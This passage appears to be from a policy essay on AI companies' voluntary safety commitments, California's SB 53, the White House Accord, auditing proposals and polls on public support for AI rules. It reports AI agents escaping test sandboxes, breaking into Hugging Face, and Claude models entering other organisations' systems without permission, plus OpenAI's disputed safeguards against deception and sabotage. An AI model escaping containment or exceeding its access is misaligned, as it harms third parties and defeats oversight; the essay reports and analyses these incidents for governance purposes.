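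Askell and colleagues suggest judging such agreements by whether the competition they limit helps or harms the public. Companies would often like to escape a price war because it lowers their profits, but the public benefits from it and the law rightly protects it. Competition that leads companies to skip safety tests can harm people who never bought the product, so an agreement to run those tests has a better claim to approval than an agreement on prices. An agreement to slow progress falls in between, because it may prevent disasters but also delays useful products and may protect the leading companies' profits.

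Government supervision would address some of Gomez's and Ferguson's concerns. A public authority could check that each restriction served safety and that smaller companies had a say in it. The planned Standards Authority would have no such supervision. If its largest members paid for most of the testing, as Olson's theory predicts, they would probably expect a large say in the standards.

Other critics doubt that the industry needs collective rules at all. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, maintains that companies already have reason to be careful. He is partly right, since unsafe products can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. But customers often can't tell how safe an AI model is, and the people it harms may not be customers. The agents in OpenAI's test, for example, attacked Hugging Face, which was not the customer. A very large accident could also cost more than the responsible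 company can pay.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the warnings about AI "irresponsible" and suggested they were part of a coordinated campaign. He believes each company is responsible for releasing its own products safely. He also told the journalist Ezra Klein that if AI companies can't make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). Huang has a point about predictions, since nobody can show that agents will take over the internet within a year, but the break-in has already happened. Shutting down unsafe labs would also require someone to find out which companies can't make their models safe, ideally before they release them.

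### Supporting a rule and losing ground by it

Most of what the chief executives endorsed in September would require little of them. Amodei committed Anthropic to only the first of his three steps, and Altman promised the same. Evaluators may embarrass a company or report its mistakes, but their presence alone does not slow its research. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in his newsletter *The Future, Now and Then*, Karpf (2026) objects to comparing evaluators with bank supervisors, who have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

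Companies could fall well behind at the second step, which depends on their rivals and on the government. A chief executive who refuses to take it alone can still be sincere. In the five-firm example, each firm would gladly have voted for a rule requiring all of them to take the precaution, although none would take it alone. But a company that only wanted to burden its competitors might vote the same way, so a company's support for a rule is weak evidence of its motives.

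A company's past sacrifices are better evidence. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because it could help people attack computer systems, and it presumably lost some sales as a result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when this requires a sacrifice, but thinks that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice. OpenAI also made a sacrifice when it paused after the break-in, but the pause followed an accident in its own tests, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI would stop for the sake of a common rule.

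Karpf observes that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares. This doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, because delaying the sale would not by itself have made any model safer. But the sale brings in new investors who expect growth, and a company that has promised them growth may find it harder to hold back a profitable model.

Anthropic's account of how good practices spread has a similar weakness. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This is a clever way to spread practices that attract good staff, but it can't do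 much for a precaution that costs a company more than it brings in, such as a long delay to a valuable model.

In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But the promise left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was safe enough to deserve its help, and a company in a close race can easily find reasons to doubt a competitor.

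A promise to slow down would be more convincing if it named a measurable limit, took effect once particular rivals had accepted the same limit, and let an outsider decide whether each company had kept to it. A careful company would not fall behind by being the only one to slow down, and a company that refused to sign could no longer blame its rivals. Nothing the industry endorsed that autumn met all three conditions. On 4 December, executives from the leading developers attended the Buckingham Palace launch of ten AI principles their companies had helped draft. Like the White House Accord, the principles carry no penalties, and according to Freedom Bunker, none of the companies had formally signed them.

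## What AI developers have done with the commitments they made

The principles launched at Buckingham Palace follow several earlier promises. In July 2023 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and four other companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept them.

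### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

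The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. For some of the questions, the table shows how many companies passed each one.

| Does the company show that it... | Companies that passed, of 16 |
|---|---|
| reports what its model can do? | 16 |
| belongs to a forum for sharing safety information? | 16 |
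| reports what its model should not be used for? | 15 |
| shares safety information with other companies? | 9 |
| belongs to a forum that shares information on risks? | 7 |
| shares non-public safety information with government? | 2 |
| tests for all the dangers listed in the pledge? | 2 |
| has a programme to detect threats from its own staff? | 1 |
| helps citizens understand the technology? | 0 |

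Companies did best on promises that required little of them. Describing what a model can do, for example, also helps advertise it. All 16 companies passed the first question about forums because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, whether or not they told it anything useful. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made images and sound, but those that made neither passed automatically. The eight that made them averaged 84%.

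The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, which is impossible if, as it reports, eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. A zero means only that a company had published too little evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep its defences secret. Companies have little reason for secrecy about rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where they scored 34%, because a reward can attract reports only if people know about it.

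A pass can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta received a pass for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Each scored at least 66%, and they averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped a little. The Forum publishes advice on meeting such commitments, and most of the companies that passed the question on sharing information about risks did so because they were members. But that question was one of 30 and accounts for about 3 points of the 34-point gap.

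More of the gap probably comes from selection. The Forum's members are large developers of advanced models, and the pledges suit them better than companies that mostly build on other people's models and have few weights to protect. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, well above the best non-member, IBM, at 53.3%. They had joined the Forum only seven months before the cut-off, a short time for a trade body to change a company that much.

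Inflection is evidence for the opposite conclusion. It signed in the first round with the six companies that founded or later joined the Forum, but it never joined and scored 36.7%. However, Microsoft hired away most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so it is a poor comparison. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study can't show how much either the Forum or the pledges changed the companies' behavior.

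### Seoul and the European code

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The European Union (EU) then drew up a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Companies can follow the code to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began in August 2025.

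The table compares these promises with the grades in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Seoul pledge | Published a framework | EU code | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Signed | C+ |
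| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Signed | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Yes | Signed | C |
| Meta | Signed | Yes | Refused | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Signed | No | No public position | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No | No public position | D− |
| xAI | Signed | Yes | Signed the safety chapter only | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No | No public position | F |
| Mistral | Signed | No | Signed | F |

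Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the European code, but it had published no framework two years after Seoul and ranked last. Meta refused to sign the European code but published a framework and ranked fourth. Whether a company signs is therefore a poor guide to what it will do next.

The grades are also an imperfect measure of conduct. The experts relied mainly on published documents and a questionnaire that four of the nine companies did not answer, so even a careful company scores badly if it says nothing. The experts also graded matters outside these pledges, such as military work and the treatment of whistleblowers.

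Publishing a framework only partly fulfills the Seoul promise, because the framework also has to limit what the company does. The reviewers found that few frameworks quantify the level of danger that would trigger stronger safeguards, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has exceeded its own limit. At OpenAI, senior leaders can overrule the internal group that advises on safety. At xAI, nobody has clear authority to act when a model reaches a threshold.

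The AI Act still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the code. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine appears to have been made public by early December, so the threat is still untested, but it is much larger than any threat attached to the voluntary pledges.

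### California makes companies keep their own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of the Seoul promise into law. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, a developer of such models with yearly revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The developer may change the framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, the National Law Review reports, which is less than half an hour's revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion a year.

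The first alleged breach came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that the framework required at that level, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It admitted that it had no definitive test of such independence and relied on substitutes. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

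Chayes and Chayes found similar disputes over unclear wording in treaties, but in those cases the other side had helped write the text. OpenAI alone wrote and interpreted this rule, and it ran the tests that determined whether the rule applied. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thinks SB 53 requires very little, since a company can choose its own plan and amend it. The law may even encourage companies to promise less, since that leaves them fewer promises to break.

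SB 53 also did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Developers have to tell the state about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the term covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. The term also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI made the break-in public anyway, and in August it asked California to add rules to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. A new rule would bind OpenAI's rivals too, so asking for one put OpenAI at much less of a disadvantage than adopting the same rule alone.

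### What companies disclose and what outsiders find

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during tests, but had told the public about only 27. If this is right, anyone relying on OpenAI's publications would have missed about two thirds of the incidents.

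No court has ruled on these allegations yet. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that some may have been minor. The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the orders and the loss of profits probably matter more.

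Outsiders have checked some of what happened in July, but the evidence from their investigation and from leaks came after the damage was done. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the attack, according to KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on leaked company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the attack.

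Checks beforehand are weaker. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, and OpenAI said outside tests finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. Tests that finish so late would have been little help in July, when most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

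A company that discloses its failures can also look worse than one that keeps quiet. When the break-in became public in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments. Meta has since reported an incident, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The remaining developers may have safer tests, or they may have had incidents they haven't disclosed. The California lawsuit could make companies more honest, because it challenges misleading statements. It could also lead their lawyers to advise disclosing less, unless the law requires every developer to report the same kinds of incident.

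### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some companies have also changed what they promise. Four of the five developers with published frameworks have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers describe the current policies as follows:

- Anthropic's policy used to commit it to a pause even if it paused alone. Version 3.0 replaced this with a "consideration" of pausing that depends on what competitors do.
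- OpenAI's framework "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors".
- Google DeepMind has "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Meta has also retreated from its own.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. But there is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, it loses customers to them and the world may be no safer. A company under heavy pressure might also break an unconditional promise, so a conditional promise it intends to keep could be worth more.

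The clauses are a form of conditional compliance, like that of Levi's taxpayers, who pay as long as enough others do. Such behaviour can support a rule for centuries, as it did on Valencia's canals, but the farmers there could watch one another and take cheats to court. An AI developer decides for itself whether its rivals are careful enough, usually without seeing their internal practices, and responds to those it judges careless by lowering its own safeguards. This does not punish the rivals, and it puts the public in more danger.

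The number of others who have to comply also matters. Taxpayers may tolerate a few cheats, but a developer worried about losing its lead may react if even one rival cheats. Suppose five developers each promise to keep strict safeguards as long as all four rivals do. All five keep the promise, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that any given rival has broken it. That makes 20 judgments, and if the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 64%. A developer that makes this mistake then relaxes its safeguards, which gives the others a real reason to relax theirs.

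If all five companies accepted one trusted evaluator's verdict on each company, there would be only five judgments. With the same error rate, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 23%. The clauses would therefore be much less dangerous if an outsider decided when a company could use them and the company had to restore its safeguards once its rivals caught up.

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had attached similar conditions to slowing down. Each endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute notes that no company offered to go first, and that the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause. Actors in an assurance problem behave this way when they have no assurance that the others will stop too.

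SB 53 can't solve this, because a developer that uses an exception in its own framework is still complying with the framework. The law probably didn't start the retreat either, since OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, months before SB 53 passed.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 applies the same commitments to several rivals at once. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The two-page document sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, as Infosecurity Magazine reports:

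1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

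Each layer sensibly checks the one before it, but the company still appoints everyone in the chain. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It creates no new legal duties, though it allows that governments might later turn the measures into law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. OpenAI's board, for instance, has had a safety committee since 2024. If a company had already taken or promised a step, its compliance would show little about the Accord's effect.

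The 2023 pledges had no timetable. The Accord had none at first, but on 3 December the White House met the six companies and announced several dates, according to CNA (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls to keep models out of systems they should not enter |
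| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

None of these dates has passed, so no company can have missed one yet. Outsiders can already check whether a company has named an auditor and whether its board has a suitable committee. They can also see some costly decisions, such as OpenAI's decision on 28 September to halt the release of a new model over safety concerns. That was the day before the signing, so the decision can't be attributed to the Accord.

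By February it should be easy to tell whether each company has met the deadlines, if it publishes the auditor's name, the new standards and the date of the board meeting. The 2023 pledges were harder to check, and Wang and colleagues had to search through hundreds of documents to do it. But all four deadlines concern staff, procedures and meetings. Chemical companies passed similar audits of their management systems under Responsible Care, with no measurable effect on pollution or accidents. An auditor hired on 31 December would also have only a month to examine anything before the board committee meets.

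Outsiders would learn much more from the auditor's access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which the paper recommends that leading developers reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the whole company instead of one model. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, so they have an interest in raising demand. But the paper's reasons for distrusting a company's own account fit the dispute over OpenAI's 80 incidents.

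Good evidence in early 2027 would therefore include the terms on which each auditor works. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes, records of how a company uses its computers and minutes of its decisions, and to interview staff. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want to prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The audits also need to cover models that a company uses only internally. A company could also publish how many times it lost control of a model, how many faults its auditor found and how many of those the company had fixed, and let the auditor confirm the figures. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could certify these auditors if it launches in time.

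A company that ignored the Accord would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but one that falsely claimed to comply might also face legal action. California is already suing OpenAI over allegedly misleading statements about safety, and SB 53 forbids large developers to mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. These laws punish a company more readily for lying about its safeguards than for having weak ones, so a cautious company might describe its compliance as vaguely as possible.

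A company would give the strongest evidence of compliance if it held back a valuable model because its auditor had found a fault, while its rivals kept releasing theirs. Even if every company is sincere, that may not happen by the end of January, because auditors may not find anything serious that soon.

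## Whether users want safety rules enough to accept their costs

An AI company would have a strong reason to keep its safety promises if customers left whenever it broke them. In one version of the three-population model, users come close to this by adopting a system only if its regulator enforces the rules. Real people deal with AI in several roles and may want different things in each. A hospital manager might vote for a candidate who promises compulsory safety tests, at home use whichever chatbot refuses least, and at work reject a product because the seller can't produce its test results. These choices aren't necessarily inconsistent, because she is choosing a rule for everybody as a citizen and a product for herself as a customer, while as a business buyer she has to answer for mistakes.

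### What voters say when a rule has a cost

Americans who have an opinion on slowing AI down mostly favour it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 55% said it would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But people can support a rule in a poll without giving anything up, so the most useful questions mention something they might have to give up.

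Several other pollsters have asked such questions. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports interviews with 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a national Gallup survey, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News survey of registered voters from December 2025. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland asked 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 whether AI that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, should have to pass tests before general use.

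| Pollster | Cost or competing aim | For safety | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |
| Gallup | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| University of Maryland | Higher prices and less innovation | 79% | 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% | 23% |

Telling people that safety rules could slow AI development seems to reduce their support very little. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July poll of 1,690 adults, found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems when the question mentioned no drawback, only 3 points more than Quinnipiac found for independent standards "even if it slows down AI development". However, the Hugging Face break-in became public between the two polls and may have raised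 support in the later one.

People worry more about falling behind other countries. In the Gallup survey, 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In Quinnipiac's, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), nobody asked them to rank this against safety. Most of the 2,051 adults in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted AI to slow down and also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. Support for a slowdown could therefore fall if China visibly took the lead.

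The evidence on whether people would accept higher prices is weaker. In the Maryland survey, an argument that government intervention would raise consumers' costs and hurt innovation convinced 60% of respondents, yet 79% favoured compulsory testing. The argument gave no amount of money, and none of the questions in the table asked people to accept a particular price rise or a less useful product, so the answers are weak evidence of what people would give up themselves.

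Poll answers also depend on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI rules. Only 38% preferred a ban when the alternative was allowing them with safety rules. Some support for drastic measures is probably a protest against having no rules.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries compared pairs of invented regulations. The regulations differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies ran them, and whether they were national or international. People chose regulations that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%. The preference for safety was strongest in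 Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India and not statistically significant in China.

### What customers do when a safeguard gets in the way

People who distrust AI often keep using it. A Quinnipiac University poll found in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it worsened. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), even the heaviest users want more regulation.

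Customers usually notice a safeguard when a chatbot refuses a request. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how many give up at that point. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse one person's request and answer a nearly identical one from someone else. Kireyev looked for such pairs in the logs of 15 models and compared how often people sent another message after a refusal with how often they did so after an answer.

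The data allowed precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal made people less likely to continue the conversation, by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six it had no clear effect. The biggest drop was with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and it had shrunk to about 10 points by the January 2024 version. These are old models, many of their users were enthusiasts and testers, and ending a conversation is a much smaller step than switching to another company. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the written replies to a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further.

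People may even prefer a wrong answer to none. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a mix of correct and false answers, and most participants also saw refusals. Participants could tell that the false answers were less accurate, but still found them more satisfying than refusals. They also didn't rate the system's answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused. Explaining the refusals made them more acceptable only when they were rare. The chatbot refused because it lacked reliable information, so people might be more forgiving when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request.

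Developers can soften the effect of refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that flat refusals drew the worst reactions and partial answers the mildest. But developers compete in public rankings, where refusals do badly. Kireyev cites a study of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Models won 8% of comparisons when they refused on ethical grounds and 36% otherwise, although differences between the requests may explain part of the gap.

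Few people pay for a precaution even when they are the ones at risk. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Those who did know had taken more steps to protect themselves, and knowing predicted these steps better than worry did.

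Zou also asked people to choose between hypothetical plans with different prices and privacy terms. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations, but only $2.97 to stop the company from training on them. A company that wants to catch somebody planning an attack may need staff to read suspicious conversations, so many customers would apparently pay to avoid a precaution that protects other people.

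Customers have other options. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different assistants for different tasks. But trust alone doesn't seem to make many of them switch. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Anthropic's Claude more than ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for only 7%. Saved conversations and preferences also make switching harder.

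Companies respond when customers lose something they value. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Users who saw the old model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist protested under the slogan #keep4o, and OpenAI temporarily restored it for paying customers, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) attributes the protest to users' reliance on the model at work, their attachment to it and their anger at having no choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that nearly 10% of the campaign's posts were mainly about users' rights and AI governance. Customers might fight just as hard to keep a popular model that its developer had to withdraw because it was dangerous.

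People who want no safeguards can also leave the large companies' products and retrain an open-weight model to refuse less, or download a copy that somebody else has altered. It is hard to know how many people use these altered models, because the models can run on private computers. If the large companies made their chatbots refuse more, some customers would probably switch to altered models, and the refusals would then prevent less harm than the companies expected.

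### When choosing a product rewards safety

Customers reward the safer company if they would suffer the harm themselves, can tell which product is safer and can easily switch. These conditions hold fairly well when a coding assistant deletes its users' files, but not when a model helps a stranger attack a hospital, because the harm falls on the hospital and its patients rather than on the company's customers.

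Suppose 100 million people use AI assistants, and a safer design would cost each of them $6 a year. If the design protects only the person who buys it, by cutting their yearly chance of a $1,000 loss from 2% to 1%, it is worth $10 a year to them, so a well-informed customer will buy it.

Suppose instead that the danger is a disaster that would cost each of the 100 million people $1,000. The yearly risk again falls from 2% to 1% if they all switch, and each person who switches contributes an equal share of the reduction. A rule that makes everyone switch is still worth $10 to each person and costs them $6. But a person who switches alone reduces the risk by only a hundred-millionth of a percentage point, which is worth a hundred-thousandth of a cent to them. The same person can therefore sensibly vote for the rule and refuse to buy the safer product. This is Olson's problem of the large group,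 and better information wouldn't solve it.

Customers would also struggle to learn from experience. The chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is 82% at a yearly risk of 2% and 90% at a yearly risk of 1%, so customers could infer very little from such a decade about which design they had been using.

### Businesses, insurers and governments as buyers

Large organisations are better placed to press developers, because they sign big contracts, employ experts and can demand documents before they buy. They also choose products for many other people. In Zou's survey, employers or schools provided 72% of the paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot.

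Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that buyers, insurers, auditors and investors can give developers financial reasons to be careful. In their formula, the value of an AI investment to a cautious company is

E(X) − λσ(X),

where E(X) is the average return, σ(X) measures how much the return could vary, and λ is how strongly the company dislikes risk. Suppose one product would earn a company $10 million on average, with a σ of $4 million, while a better-tested one would earn $9 million, with a σ of $2 million. If λ is 1.5, the first is worth $4 million and the second $6 million, so the company buys the better-tested product. But it counts only its own gains and losses, and will ignore harm to outsiders unless it expects to pay for it.

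Insurers can make the cost of carelessness more obvious. Tomei and colleagues describe how owners of commercial buildings made improvements such as new roofs after insurers raised their premiums. Cyber insurers charge more to companies with weak defences, or refuse to cover them. AI is harder to insure because insurers can't easily see why a model fails. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could bring claims from all of them at once.

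Some AI sellers have promised business customers unlimited compensation to keep sales up. This promise gives the seller a good reason not to harm its customers, but it also leaves them with less reason to check what they are buying.

Governments are large buyers too, and unlike most companies they are supposed to care about people outside the contract. A government could require outside safety tests in its contracts, much as Ford required its suppliers to get an environmental certificate. If the developer sells the same model to everyone, other customers and the public also benefit from those tests. But a government that badly wants the most capable model may waive its conditions.

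There is little evidence yet that any of these buyers have made AI safer. Tomei and colleagues rely mainly on cases from other industries, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect the public. Zou found that people whose employers restricted AI use had adopted an average of 0.17 more privacy protections, out of a possible five, after allowing for differences such as education and concern. This correlation is small and concerns how people use AI rather than how companies build it.

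### How far users can press developers

Users have good reason to accept precautions that developers take before releasing a product, such as outside tests and better protection of model weights. These may delay a model or raise its price a little, but they don't interrupt anybody's work. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% also supported being able to shut down the most powerful systems. Users are more likely to resist frequent refusals, staff reading their conversations and the loss of a model they rely on. Customers will therefore complain quickly to a developer about an overcautious chatbot, but probably not about a missing audit.

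People also care who checks the companies. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems, while 37% wanted each company to do so. Verasight found that 43% thought industry-drafted rules were meant mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI will have to overcome this suspicion for its certificates to influence buyers.

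For dangers to the public, people can do more as voters than as customers. In early October 2026, 80% of Democratic and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter regulation, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. But Navigator Research found that Americans give AI a lower priority than inflation and the economy. Few think either major party is better at handling AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Voters who want stricter rules may therefore have no obvious party to reward, and many will vote on other issues.

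## What governments share, and where they compete

Voters who want stricter AI rules need governments to write them, and governments have interests of their own. Every government would lose if nobody could switch off an AI system that was doing serious damage. None wants terrorists to get expert help with biological weapons. In November 2025 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact to ban the use of AI for terrorism, according to The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*. Governments also depend on computer networks that AI can attack. In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attackers had used AI.

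Governments also have competing interests. A lead in AI may bring military power, and AI companies bring investment. Countries without leading companies worry about depending on foreign models. According to *Chatham House*'s account of why cooperation on AI has stalled, medium-sized powers in this position are less willing to regulate strictly because they fear losing access to the technology.

### Where the main governments stand

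The United States has been the most openly opposed to international rules. President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that its Department of Justice would watch the technology, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The day before, he wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", as Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reports.

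Trump's tone later softened a little. Reuters reported in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. News agencies disagree about whether he then opposed any "robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*) or any "globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). The second version would leave room for strict American rules.

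A new task force may settle what those rules are. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to study the risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Trump has not said what powers it will have.

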